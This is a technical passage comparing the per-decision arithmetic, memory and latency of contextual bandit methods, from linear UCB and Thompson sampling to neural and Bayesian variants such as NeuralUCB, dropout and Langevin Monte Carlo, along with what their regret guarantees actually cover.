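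Fitting the model takes much more computation than in linear regression, where two running totals, $X^\top X$ and $X^\top r$, hold everything the estimate needs. The maximum likelihood estimate in a generalized linear model solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - \mu(x_i^\top\theta)\big)x_i = 0.$$

In GLM-UCB, $\theta$ is inside a nonlinear link function, so the system has to keep all the observations and go through them again for each new value of $\theta$ it tries. Filippi and colleagues recommend Newton's method, which builds a $d \times d$ matrix from all $n$ observations at each iteration. With a million observations and 100 features, that takes about ten billion multiply-adds. GLM-UCB as published refits before every choice, so the visitor would have to wait for this computation. If a system refits in the background instead, the computation counts as training.

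*Scalable Generalized Linear Bandits* (Jun, Bhargava and Nowak, 2017) introduces GLOC, an algorithm that avoids the refit by updating its estimate using only the latest observation. Its memory use and time per round therefore do not grow with the amount of data. In a test with ten features and 3,000 rounds of simulated clicks, GLOC's regret did not differ significantly from that of UCB-GLM, which refits and took much longer to run.

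GLOC did less well in *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It was the fastest method tested on simulated clicks, but its regret was relatively large, probably because the link function is flat for some scores. GLOC's regret bound grows in proportion to $\kappa$, the reciprocal of the function's smallest slope over the range of possible scores. Jun and colleagues used a weight vector of length 1, which gives a $\kappa$ of about 5, while Zhang and colleagues used lengths of 3, 5 and 7, which give 21, 137 and 963. Click rates in real advertising are usually low, which puts them on a flat part of the curve.

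Zhang and colleagues' method also uses each observation only once, but its leading regret term does not grow with $\kappa$. Each round takes on the order of $d^3 + Kd^2$ operations, with the $d^3$ term for the update and the $Kd^2$ term for scoring. In a test with counts as rewards, it needed about a thousandth of the computation of the best method that refits, and its regret was modestly higher.

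Another option is to refit rarely. Zhang and colleagues point out that one algorithm that does this has a low average time per round but still goes through all the data in some rounds. A service with a deadline would miss it in each of those rounds unless the refit ran on another machine.

### Drawing from a linear posterior

With a linear model, the draw in Thompson sampling comes from a Gaussian:

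$$\theta' \sim N(m, A^{-1}), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a x_{t,a}^\top\theta'.$$

A computer can produce the draw in four steps.

1. Factor the matrix as $A = LL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular (a Cholesky factorisation). This takes about $d^3/6$ multiply-adds.
2. Draw a vector $\zeta$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers.
3. Solve $L^\top z = \zeta$. Because $L^\top$ is triangular, the last equation has one unknown, the one before it has two, and so on, so working backwards takes about $d^2/2$ multiply-adds.
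4. Set $\theta' = m + z$.

The vector $z$ equals $(L^\top)^{-1}\zeta$, so its covariance is $(L^\top)^{-1}L^{-1} = A^{-1}$, as required.

Only the factorisation takes cubic time, and it depends only on the data. In *Distilled Thompson Sampling*, Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy (2020) therefore compute the factor once after each batch of data and store it until the next batch, so each draw takes time of order $d^2$. Pan and colleagues' figure of $d^3$ per decision applies if the system factors the matrix again for every visitor. Even a system that learns from each click as it arrives can avoid this, because each click makes a rank-one change to $A$, and $L$ can be updated in time of order $d^2$.

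Linear Thompson sampling draws its weights independently of the request, so a system can prepare a stock of weight vectors between updates and use a fresh one for each visitor. Choosing an action then takes the same $Kd$ multiply-adds as a greedy policy. LinUCB has no equivalent shortcut when features change with the request, because its bonus depends on those features, which are unknown until the visitor arrives.

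The number of draws per decision depends on whether the actions share weights. If all $K$ candidates share one weight vector, they must also share one draw, because separate draws would discard the correlations between their rewards. The total computation is then of order $d^2 + Kd$. If each action has its own weights, the system needs one draw from each of $K$ posteriors, and the total is of order $Kd^2$. Namkoong and colleagues used separate weights in their experiments because a linear model with shared weights cannot represent interactions between context and action if its input is just a list of their features. For example, it cannot learn that young visitors prefer one ad and older visitors another unless someone adds a feature for that combination.

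*Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016) uses the same sampler for generalized linear models, but widens the distribution by a constant that depends on the flattest part of the link function. Widening takes almost no computation, though the model still has to be refitted or updated online, as described above.

### A request with 100 features and 300 candidates

The table gives the number of multiply-adds for one decision with $d = 100$ and $K = 300$. It leaves out generating random numbers and finding the highest score, which take little computation by comparison. LinUCB's matrix inverse is already computed before the decision.

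| Policy | Formula | Multiply-adds | Relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $Kd$ | 30,000 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling, shared weights, stored factor | $d^2/2 + Kd$ | 35,000 | 1.2 |
| Thompson sampling, shared weights, new factor | $d^3/6 + d^2/2 + Kd$ | 202,000 | 6.7 |
| Thompson sampling, separate weights, stored factors | $K(d^2/2 + d)$ | 1.53 million | 51 |
| LinUCB | $K(d^2 + 2d)$ | 3.06 million | 102 |

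With shared weights and a stored factor, Thompson sampling takes 17 percent more arithmetic than a greedy policy. LinUCB takes 87 times as much as this version of Thompson sampling, although it would be the faster method according to the orders of growth that Pan and colleagues give. Even if the system factors the matrix again for every request, Thompson sampling needs about a fifteenth of LinUCB's arithmetic, because it does its cubic step once per request while LinUCB does its quadratic step 300 times. Storing the factors matters most with separate weights, where 300 new factorisations would otherwise bring the total to about 52 million operations.

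With shared weights, the greedy policy keeps 100 numbers in memory, Thompson sampling about 5,000, and LinUCB about 10,000, all of which are trivial amounts. With separate weights, Thompson sampling keeps about 1.5 million numbers and LinUCB about 3 million.

So the second step of Pan and colleagues' argument, that deciding is slow even after the posterior has been computed, holds for LinUCB but not for linear Thompson sampling with shared weights. It also holds for Thompson sampling with separate weights, unless the system draws its samples in advance.

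A greedy linear policy is also a harsh baseline for LinUCB, because it needs far less computation than a greedy neural network. The small advertising network described earlier needs about 42,000 multiplications per ad, or 12.6 million for 300 candidates. LinUCB with 100 features needs about a quarter of that, so a company that can run the network greedily can also run LinUCB.

### From arithmetic to delay

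Doing a hundred times the arithmetic may add little to the total wait. If a processor completes ten billion multiply-adds a second, LinUCB's 3.06 million take about 0.3 milliseconds, while Google's bidding deadlines for advertisers start at 80 milliseconds. Fetching the visitor's data and sending the reply over the network could easily take longer than computing the bonuses.

Processors also run some calculations much faster than others. LinUCB with a shared matrix can score all 300 candidates in one matrix multiplication, which reuses each entry of $A^{-1}$ 300 times and splits easily among parallel units. With a separate matrix for each candidate, the processor uses each entry only once. The 300 matrices occupy about 12 megabytes at four bytes per number, and reading them from main memory may take longer than the arithmetic. Solving a triangular system is harder to run in parallel because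 each unknown depends on the ones before it.

Fixed overheads can matter more than arithmetic or memory. Namkoong and colleagues found that linear Thompson sampling took 0.7 milliseconds per decision with two actions and 117 features, but 4.0 milliseconds with 20 actions and 17 features, even though the second problem needs only about a quarter of the arithmetic. They drew weights separately for each action, and starting 20 small calculations probably took longer than carrying them out.

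With many features, however, the arithmetic determines the delay. At $d = 10{,}000$, LinUCB needs 30 billion multiply-adds for 300 candidates, which would take three seconds at the same speed, and its matrix would fill 400 megabytes. Shared Thompson sampling with a stored factor would need 53 million multiply-adds, or about five milliseconds, and 3 million if the sample were drawn beforehand. The factorisation would take about 17 seconds, but no visitor would have to wait for it.

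LinUCB needs much less computation when features are sparse. Advertising models often encode a category, such as the visitor's city, as a long list of zeros with a single 1. If 25 such categories describe each candidate, only 25 features are non-zero, and the bonus uses $25^2 = 625$ entries of the inverse matrix however large $d$ is. LinUCB still has to keep the whole matrix in memory, and every update changes much of it.

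Approximating the matrix saves both time and memory. According to *Scalable LinUCB* (2025), exact rank-one updates do not scale to large numbers of features and actions because they still require dense $d \times d$ matrices. An approximation can keep only the $r$ directions in which the data have been most informative and treat all the others alike. Computing a bonus then takes on the order of $dr$ operations. With 10,000 features and $r = 50$, that is about 500,000 operations instead of 100 million. However, the uncertainty estimate is less accurate in the directions that the approximation drops.

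### Very large sets of actions

All the counts so far are proportional to $K$, because the system scores every candidate. When the actions are items in a large catalogue, even greedy scoring may take too long. Jun and colleagues give the example of a shopper who rates pictures of shoes while the system picks the next picture to show.

A greedy linear policy can avoid scoring every item. It looks for the item whose vector $x$ has the largest inner product with one query vector, $\hat\theta$. This problem is called maximum inner product search, and good approximate methods exist for it. Some of them hash the items into buckets in advance, so that items with a large inner product with a query are likely to share its bucket. The system then scores only the items in the matching buckets. According to Jun and colleagues, search time for $K$ items grows roughly as $K^\rho$, with $\rho$ often between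 0.4 and 0.8. For a million items, $K^\rho$ is between about 250 and 63,000.

Thompson sampling can use the same index, since it only replaces $\hat\theta$ with $\theta'$. An increasing link function makes no difference, because it leaves the ranking of the items unchanged. The UCB score cannot use the index, because the square root in its bonus cannot be written as an inner product between a fixed vector for each item and a common query.

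Jun and colleagues get round this by using the variance in place of the standard deviation. Their algorithm, QGLOC, chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big[x_a^\top\hat\theta + c_t\,x_a^\top V^{-1}x_a\big],$$

where $V$ is the equivalent of $A$ and $c_t$ sets the size of the bonus. The variance is a sum of the products $x_ix_j$ of pairs of features, each multiplied by an entry of $V^{-1}$. The whole score is therefore an inner product, but between vectors with $d + d^2$ entries. With 100 features, the query has 10,100 entries instead of 100. Hashing thus reduces the number of items that the system scores, while the work for each one still grows with $d^2$.

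The three options also have different regret bounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as $d$ for the original UCB rule, $d^{5/4}$ for QGLOC and $d^{3/2}$ for Thompson sampling. For 100 features, these factors are 100, about 316 and 1,000. They are upper limits and don't predict actual regret. Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB in Chapelle and Li's advertising simulation, despite its weaker bound.

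Hashing sometimes misses the best item, and the bounds for QGLOC and Thompson sampling no longer apply when it does. Jun and colleagues prove a separate bound for QGLOC that allows for hashing errors, but the construction needs memory that grows with the number of rounds. In their simulation of 5,000 rounds with 100,000 actions, using hashing to score only 1 percent of the actions raised regret moderately for both QGLOC and Thompson sampling.

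An index is useful only if the items' vectors stay the same from one request to the next. Some models that combine user and item features meet this condition because they keep the two in separate vectors. Li and colleagues, for instance, built their condensed features from a model with the score $\phi_u^\top W\phi_a$, where $\phi_u$ describes the user, $\phi_a$ describes the article and $W$ is a matrix of weights. A system can index the vectors $\phi_a$ and compute the query $W^\top\phi_u$ when the user arrives. Thompson sampling would draw $W$ and change only the query.

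When each action has its own weights, the visitor's features become the query and the weight vectors $\theta_a$ become the indexed items. A greedy policy can keep that index until the next update, but Thompson sampling would have to rebuild it each time it draws new weights for every action.

Some action sets are infinite, such as all the ways to divide an advertising budget among channels under linear constraints. Finding the best division for a greedy policy or a Thompson draw is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. Jun and colleagues note that the corresponding UCB problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known.

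## Confidence bounds from all the weights of a neural network

LinUCB computes its bonus from the candidate's features, and the bonus is valid only if the expected reward is linear in those features. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) extended the method to neural networks by replacing the features with the network's gradient. Its algorithm, NeuralUCB, allows for uncertainty in every weight, so it needs a $p \times p$ matrix where LinUCB needs a $d \times d$ one. Few networks are small enough for that matrix to fit in memory. In practice, researchers run NeuralUCB with an approximation that the algorithm's regret guarantee does not cover.

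### The gradient as a feature vector

The gradient $g(x)$ of a network at an input $x$ is a list of $p$ numbers, one for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the prediction changes as that weight changes. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights,

$$f_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) + g(x)^\top\Delta.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\Delta$, so a network behaves like a linear model with $p$ features as long as its weights stay close to $\theta$. The two-weight network from earlier predicts $w_1w_2x$. With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ and $x = 3$, the prediction is 6 and the gradient is $(6, 3)$. If both weights rise by 0.1, the linear formula gives 6.9 and the network gives 6.93.

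NeuralUCB uses the gradient in the LinUCB formula:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \Big[f_\theta(x_{t,a}) + \gamma\sqrt{g(x_{t,a})^\top Z^{-1} g(x_{t,a})/h}\,\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the number of units in each hidden layer and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. The matrix $Z$ serves the same purpose as $A$ in LinUCB. It starts as $\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, and after each round the system adds $gg^\top/h$ to it for the chosen action.

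The trained network predicts the reward, not the linear approximation. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the network's initial gradients as fixed features and fits a linear model to them. NeuralUCB did better, which suggests that learning features helped.

### The work for one decision

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which works from the output back to the input and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A greedy policy needs backward passes only in training, while NeuralUCB needs one for every candidate at every decision. Computing the bonus then takes $p^2 + p$ multiply-adds per candidate. For the advertising network, which has 42,000 weights, that is about 1.8 billion per ad and 800 billion for a request with 450 candidates. At ten billion multiply-adds a second, the visitor would wait about 80 seconds.

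*Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling* (Dai, Shu and colleagues, 2022) and *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023) both object that NeuralUCB has to invert a $p \times p$ matrix, which takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. The system can avoid most of that work because NeuralUCB does not recompute old gradients, so each round makes only a rank-one change to $Z$. After each choice, the system can update the inverse with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which takes on the order of $p^2$ operations. But computing the bonus still takes $p^2$ multiply-adds per candidate, and the system still has to store the matrix.

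If there are fewer observations than weights, the system can instead treat the model as a Gaussian process whose kernel is the inner product of two gradients. This replaces the $p \times p$ matrix with an $n \times n$ one. With 10,000 observations, the advertising network would need about 520 million multiply-adds per ad, most of them to compute the inner products of the ad's gradient with the 10,000 stored gradients. This is less than 1.8 billion, but it grows with the number of observations.

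### The MNIST matrix and its diagonal

One of Zhou and colleagues' tests used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The system receives an image, picks one of ten digits and learns only whether it was right. The network's input has ten blocks, one for each digit the system could pick. To evaluate a digit, the system puts the image's 784 pixels in that digit's block and fills the other nine with zeros. The network therefore has 7,840 inputs and, with 100 hidden units and one output, 784,100 weights.

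The full matrix would have about $6 \times 10^{11}$ entries and take up 2.5 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Roughly nine tenths of the entries would be zero, because no single observation involves the blocks of two different digits, but the rest would still fill about 250 gigabytes.

Zhou and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the matrix, which takes three megabytes. The quantity under the square root becomes a sum of $p$ terms, each a squared gradient entry divided by a diagonal entry. A decision then takes about five times the arithmetic of a greedy one, including the forward and backward passes.

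The off-diagonal entries record which combinations of weights the data have constrained. Suppose a model has two weights, $\lambda$ is 1, and the system has observed an action with gradient $(1, 1)$ ten times. These observations give information about the sum of the two weights but none about their difference. The table shows $g^\top Z^{-1}g$ for that action and for an untried action whose predicted reward depends only on the difference, leaving out the division by $h$.

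| Candidate | Full matrix | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|
| Tried ten times, gradient $(1, 1)$ | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Never tried, gradient $(1, -1)$ | 2.00 | 0.18 |

Using only the diagonal gives the two candidates the same bonus. The approximation assigns little uncertainty to each weight because ten observations involved it, so the untried action loses most of the bonus that would have led the system to explore it.

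How much the diagonal approximation hurts depends on the problem. *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with the full matrix on a network small enough to use both, where the full matrix had 7,460 rows. On simulated data, the diagonal version had clearly higher regret. On real datasets turned into bandit problems, it did much worse at classifying mushrooms but about as well on data from the space shuttle. Jia and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance how much the approximation will hurt. When they doubled the hidden layers' width to 128 units, the full matrix no longer fitted in their graphics cards' memory.

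### Neural Thompson Sampling

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, use the same gradients to draw a random reward for each candidate:

$$\tilde r_a \sim N\big(f_\theta(x_{t,a}),\ \nu^2\sigma_a^2\big), \qquad \sigma_a^2 = \lambda\,g(x_{t,a})^\top Z^{-1}g(x_{t,a})/h.$$

The system then picks the candidate with the highest draw. The constant $\nu$ controls how much the system explores. Drawing $K$ rewards is simpler than drawing $p$ weights, but computing each variance takes as much work as computing a NeuralUCB bonus.

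Drawing a separate sample for each candidate also ignores the correlations between candidates. Suppose an old ad has a known reward of 0.5, and ten nearly identical new ads each have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the new ads share one draw, as they should, one of them beats the old ad 16 percent of the time. With ten independent draws, at least one beats it 82 percent of the time, so the system explores far more than it should given the posterior.

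Neural Thompson Sampling nevertheless did well in tests with the diagonal approximation. Over 10,000 rounds of MNIST, it made 1,583 mistakes on average, against 1,893 for an epsilon-greedy network. NeuralUCB averaged 2,072, but its results varied widely between runs. Neural Thompson Sampling also handled delayed rewards better than NeuralUCB, as Thompson sampling did in Chapelle and Li's simulation.

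Zhang and colleagues report that both gradient methods took two to three times as long as epsilon-greedy, and that bootstrapped networks, which train several models, often took more than five times as long. These figures include training and apply only to the diagonal approximation, on networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. If training took about the same time for the gradient methods as for epsilon-greedy, their decisions must have slowed down by a larger factor than their total running time did. The bootstrapped networks were slow because of training, and each of their decisions used only one network.

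Jia and colleagues timed model updates and action selection separately. Updates took a similar time for all the neural methods, but NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling took much longer to choose an action. Even with the diagonal approximation, that time grew with the number of candidates.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Zhou and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of NeuralUCB grows no faster than $\tilde d\sqrt{T}$. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ is roughly the number of directions that the gradients of the observed candidates span, and it can be far smaller than the number of weights $p$. The standard bound for linear models would be useless here because it grows with $p$. Neural Thompson Sampling has a similar guarantee.

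Both theorems require extremely wide networks. The width condition for NeuralUCB includes the terms $T^7$ and $T^6K^6$. In the MNIST test, with $T = 15{,}000$ rounds and $K = 10$ actions, the second term alone requires about $10^{31}$ hidden units, before constants and other factors, but the experiment used 100. Zhou and colleagues say their width bound is probably not tight, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of current theory.

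The proof depends on the width because the gradients of a very wide network hardly change during training. In a narrow network they do change, so $Z$ adds up gradients from many different versions of the network.

The MNIST experiment also departed from the theorem in other ways. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be at least 1, but Zhou and colleagues searched only values of 0.1 and below. They also used a constant $\gamma$ and, after the first 2,000 rounds, retrained the network only every 100 rounds. Most importantly, the proof uses the full matrix and, as Dai and colleagues note, does not account for the errors of the diagonal approximation. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the version used on MNIST, which is supported only by experiments.

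Even with the full matrix, the regret guarantee may be uninformative. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) shows that both bounds can grow at least in proportion to $T$ under the least favourable contexts and reward function. Such a bound is trivial, because expected rewards lie between fixed limits and so no policy's regret can grow faster than that. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2023) finds that, for ReLU networks, the best known estimate of the complexity term generally makes the bounds trivial when the input has more than one dimension, unless the contexts meet further restrictions. A variant of NeuralUCB has a better bound, but Salgia and colleagues say that it explores too much in practice. These results don't prove that NeuralUCB's actual regret is high.

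### Cheaper ways to use every layer

The shortcut for linear Thompson sampling also works here. Between decisions, a system can draw one random change $\Delta$ to all the weights, and then score each candidate by $f_\theta(x) + g(x)^\top\Delta$. It can track the effect of $\Delta$ from layer to layer during the forward pass, without computing the gradient itself. This takes about three times the arithmetic of a greedy decision and keeps the correlations between candidates. Drawing $\Delta$ from the full posterior still requires the huge matrix or a substitute, but that work no longer delays the decision.

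To get such draws, Dai and colleagues start a network from random weights, add a fixed random function to its output and train the sum on all the data, with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. If the network is infinitely wide, the result is a draw from the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process. Every new draw needs another training run. That is acceptable when each trial is slow, as in their experiments on tuning other machine learning models, but an advertising system would have to reuse each draw for many visitors.

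Other recent methods simplify the posterior. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a large-scale targeting system that fits a Gaussian around the weights of an already trained network and draws scores using the linear approximation. The system can switch exploration on or off without retraining. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) keeps a full covariance matrix for the last layer but only a limited number of directions for the hidden layers. With 50 directions, storing the covariance for the advertising network's hidden layers would take about two million numbers instead of 1.8 billion. Dai et al. and Deb et al. prove regret bounds for algorithms that avoid the large matrix, but some theoretical work still relies on it. For example, *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) adapts UCB to yes-or-no rewards and builds its bonus from the gradients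 of the whole network.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, avoid computing gradients at decision time. After training, their method fits a linear map that predicts the gradients of the earlier layers from the outputs of the last hidden layer. It then rescales those outputs with this map and runs ordinary Bayesian linear regression on them. The matrix has only about $h^2$ entries, and correcting for the earlier layers never lowers the variance.

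The table compares approximate costs for the advertising network with 450 candidates.

| Method | Multiply-adds per request | Relative to greedy | Extra numbers in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 million | 1 | None |
| Corrected last layer (Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues) | 26 million | 1.4 | 17,000 |
| One shared draw of $\Delta$ | 57 million | 3 | 42,000 |
| NeuralUCB, diagonal only | 95 million | 5 | 42,000 |
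| NeuralUCB, full matrix | 800 billion | 42,000 | 1.8 billion |

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested their method with Thompson sampling on the wheel bandit, a simulated problem in which the highest reward is available only in a small region of contexts. In the hardest version, the method's regret was 21.8 percent of a random policy's, compared with 55.8 percent without the correction. But a different method that models uncertainty only in the last layer reached 24.4 percent, so much of the gain may not require information from earlier layers. The correction also cannot distinguish two inputs that produce the same outputs in the last hidden layer, even if their full gradients differ.

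For very large networks, even the diagonal requires a lot of memory and computation. A reward model with nine billion weights would need another 36 gigabytes to store the diagonal at four bytes per number, and a backward pass for every response it scored. Some researchers now use the names of these methods for much smaller computations. For example, the versions of NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling in *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) compute uncertainty from the last hidden layer alone.

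## Sampling weights at decision time: variational methods, dropout and Markov chains

NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling train one network and then build a Gaussian around its weights. Other methods make uncertainty part of the training and produce a distribution from which a system can draw whole sets of weights, without needing a $p \times p$ matrix. Pan and colleagues list these Bayesian neural networks among the methods that slow decisions down considerably, but give no measurements. The slowdown depends on how the system uses the draws. Estimating an upper bound for each candidate can multiply the work by 30 or more, while Thompson sampling adds very little.

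### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Let $q(\theta)$ be a member of that family, for example a Gaussian in which all the weights are independent. The goal is to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior. The posterior contains the unknown constant $P(D)$, but an identity gets round this:

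$$\log P(D) = \mathcal{L}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,P(\theta \mid D)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbf{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(r_i \mid x_i,\theta)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big).$$

The left-hand side of the first line does not depend on $q$, so raising $\mathcal{L}(q)$ lowers the divergence by the same amount. A divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(q)$ never exceeds $\log P(D)$, which is why researchers call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data, and its second term penalises departures from the prior. Both terms can be estimated from random draws, so an optimisation problem replaces the intractable integral.

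Most applications to neural networks use the mean-field family, in which the weights are independent. In the earlier example with two weights, each weight has a marginal posterior variance of 0.52, but the closest Gaussian with independent weights gives each a variance of only 0.09. The diagonal version of NeuralUCB makes the same approximation, so both underestimate the uncertainty about the untried action.

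Such underestimates did little harm in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), although one would expect them to cause too little exploration. The paper tested linear models, which have an exact posterior for comparison. Among more than 50 configurations, Thompson sampling had an average rank of 14.3 with the mean-field approximation and 13.9 with the exact posterior. A version that kept each weight's true variance (0.52 in the example) and dropped only the correlations did much worse, ranking 33.1. It overstates the uncertainty about combinations of weights that the data have already determined, so the system keeps exploring them.

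### Bayes by Backprop and Monte Carlo dropout

Bayes by Backprop, published in 2015, fits a mean-field Gaussian to a neural network. Each weight has a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number $\zeta_j$ for each weight and set $\theta_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\zeta_j$.
2. Run the network with these weights on a batch of data and estimate the ELBO.
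3. Work backwards through the network to find how the estimate changes with each $\theta_j$, and therefore with each $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$.
4. Adjust the means and standard deviations to raise the ELBO, and discard the drawn weights.

To choose an action, the system draws weights as in the first step and runs the candidates through the resulting network.

Dropout is a common training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero on each forward pass. Normally all the units are active once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off when the network makes predictions. For each random prediction, the system draws a new mask, which lists the units to switch off, and runs the network. Riquelme and colleagues cite several papers that interpret dropout as optimising a variational objective.

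However, the spread of dropout's predictions doesn't necessarily shrink with more data. Suppose a prediction comes entirely from one unit that dropout turns off one time in five, and the true reward is always 1. The best fit predicts 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, whether there are ten observations or a million. A wide network can reduce this noise by sharing each prediction among many units, but the noise still doesn't directly measure how much the system has left to learn.

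### One forward pass or S

A UCB policy needs the mean and spread of each candidate's expected reward. No exact formula gives these for random weights in a deep network, so the system draws $S$ sets of weights and runs each of the $K$ candidates through all of them, which takes $KS$ forward passes. Thompson sampling draws only one set of weights, so it takes $K$ passes. Averaging predictions over many draws would not improve its choice, because that would remove the randomness that makes the system explore and leave the policy nearly greedy.

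The table shows the work for one request with $K = 300$ candidates and $S = 30$ draws, using the advertising network with 42,000 weights and 256 hidden units.

| Policy | Forward passes | Multiply-adds | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 300 | 12.6 million | 0 |
| Thompson sampling, dropout | 300 | 12.6 million | 256 |
| Thompson sampling, Bayes by Backprop | 300 | 12.6 million | 42,000 |
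| UCB, dropout | 9,000 | 378 million | 7,680 |
| UCB, Bayes by Backprop | 9,000 | 378 million | 1.26 million |

At ten billion multiply-adds a second, 300 passes take 1.3 milliseconds and 9,000 take 38 milliseconds, nearly half of the shortest deadline Google typically sets for bidders. Thirty processors working in parallel could cut the delay to about a millisecond, but the bidder would need 30 times the computing capacity. Asghari and colleagues built nine-billion-weight reward models to rate chatbot responses. With these models, scoring 16 responses would take 480 passes instead of 16.

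Thirty draws also give only a rough bound. If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13 percent, and the estimated mean by about 18 percent of a standard deviation. Halving these errors would take four times as many passes.

Pan and colleagues' objection therefore holds for UCB but not for Thompson sampling, which needs no more forward passes than their own method, GuideBoot.

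### Random numbers, memory and shared batches

Thompson sampling with random weights still requires drawing the weights. Bayes by Backprop needs $p$ random numbers per request, while the forward passes for $K$ candidates take about $Kp$ multiply-adds, so the draw takes a smaller share of the time when there are more candidates. If generating a random number takes as long as ten multiply-adds, the draw adds about 3 percent to the time of the forward passes with 300 candidates, but takes five times as long as the forward passes with two. As with linear Thompson sampling, the weights do not depend on the request, so the system can draw them in advance.

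Bayes by Backprop stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and it also needs memory for the drawn weights. The extra memory is trivial for the advertising network. For a model with nine billion weights, the standard deviations would take 36 gigabytes, as much as NeuralUCB's diagonal, and each set of drawn weights would take another 36. Dropout needs almost no extra memory.

Busy servers also save time by combining requests into one batch. If 20 visitors arrive together, a greedy system can score all 6,000 candidates at once, reading each weight from memory once and using it 6,000 times. If each visitor gets a separate draw, the server must do the same amount of arithmetic in 20 smaller batches, each with its own set of weights. Twenty sets occupy only 3.4 megabytes for the advertising network, but would occupy 720 gigabytes for the nine-billion-weight model.

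A system can avoid this by using one draw for everyone who arrives within, say, a second. Each visitor still has the same probability of seeing each ad, but the exploration comes in bursts. If a new ad has an 18 percent chance of winning each draw, all visitors see it during about one second in five and none see it the rest of the time.

Dropout doesn't have this problem, because a mask changes the outputs of the units, not the weights. One batch can therefore contain many requests, each with its own mask. All the candidates in a request must share a mask, but standard deep-learning software draws a new one for every row of a batch. If each row is a candidate, the system loses the correlations between candidates, as Neural Thompson Sampling does when it draws each reward separately.

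### One small random vector in place of random weights

Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Thompson Sampling via Local Uncertainty*, keep the weights fixed and randomise an extra input. One network maps the context to the mean and variance of a random vector $z$, typically with about 50 entries. A second network takes the context and a sample of $z$ and predicts the rewards of all the actions. They train both networks by maximising an ELBO for $z$.

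A decision takes one pass through each network and about 50 random numbers, however many weights the networks have. All requests use the same weights, so they can share a batch. Wang and Zhou also argue that uncertainty about weights may not translate well into uncertainty about rewards, and that $z$ affects the rewards more directly.

It is less clear that the spread of $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. Each round has its own $z$, and the system chooses the distribution of $z$ before seeing the reward. Any variation that $z$ adds to the prediction raises the average squared error, so a sufficiently flexible second network would maximise the ELBO by ignoring $z$, which would make the policy greedy. How much the system explores therefore depends on how far training is from that optimum.

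In tests on eight datasets, a version with a flexible distribution for $z$ tied for the best average rank among seven methods, at 2.5, while Bayes by Backprop averaged 4.75. But on the wheel bandit, which requires the most exploration, the flexible version's regret was 63 percent of a random policy's, compared with 38 percent for Thompson sampling with a linear model.

### Langevin Monte Carlo

A Markov chain can produce draws without assuming a family of distributions. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits*, do this with a small change to ordinary training. Let $U(\theta)$ be the training loss on past data, such as the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Each step moves the weights downhill and adds noise:

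$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla U(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\zeta,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\beta$ controls the amount of noise and $\zeta$ is a vector of $p$ standard Gaussian numbers. With small steps and enough of them, the distribution of the weights approaches one proportional to $e^{-\beta U(\theta)}$. This is the posterior if $\beta = 1$ and $U$ is the negative log posterior. The system then acts greedily on the current weights.

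A smaller step size makes the samples more accurate but requires more steps. In the earlier example with one weight, the posterior had a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. With $\eta = 0.1$, each step removes 40 percent of the distance to 1.5 and adds noise with a variance of 0.2. The starting point has almost no influence after about nine steps, but the variance settles at 0.31 instead of 0.25. With $\eta = 0.01$, the variance settles at 0.255, but it takes about 113 steps to reduce the starting point's influence by the same amount. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes the error by rejecting some of the steps, but deciding whether to reject a step requires computing the loss on all the past data.

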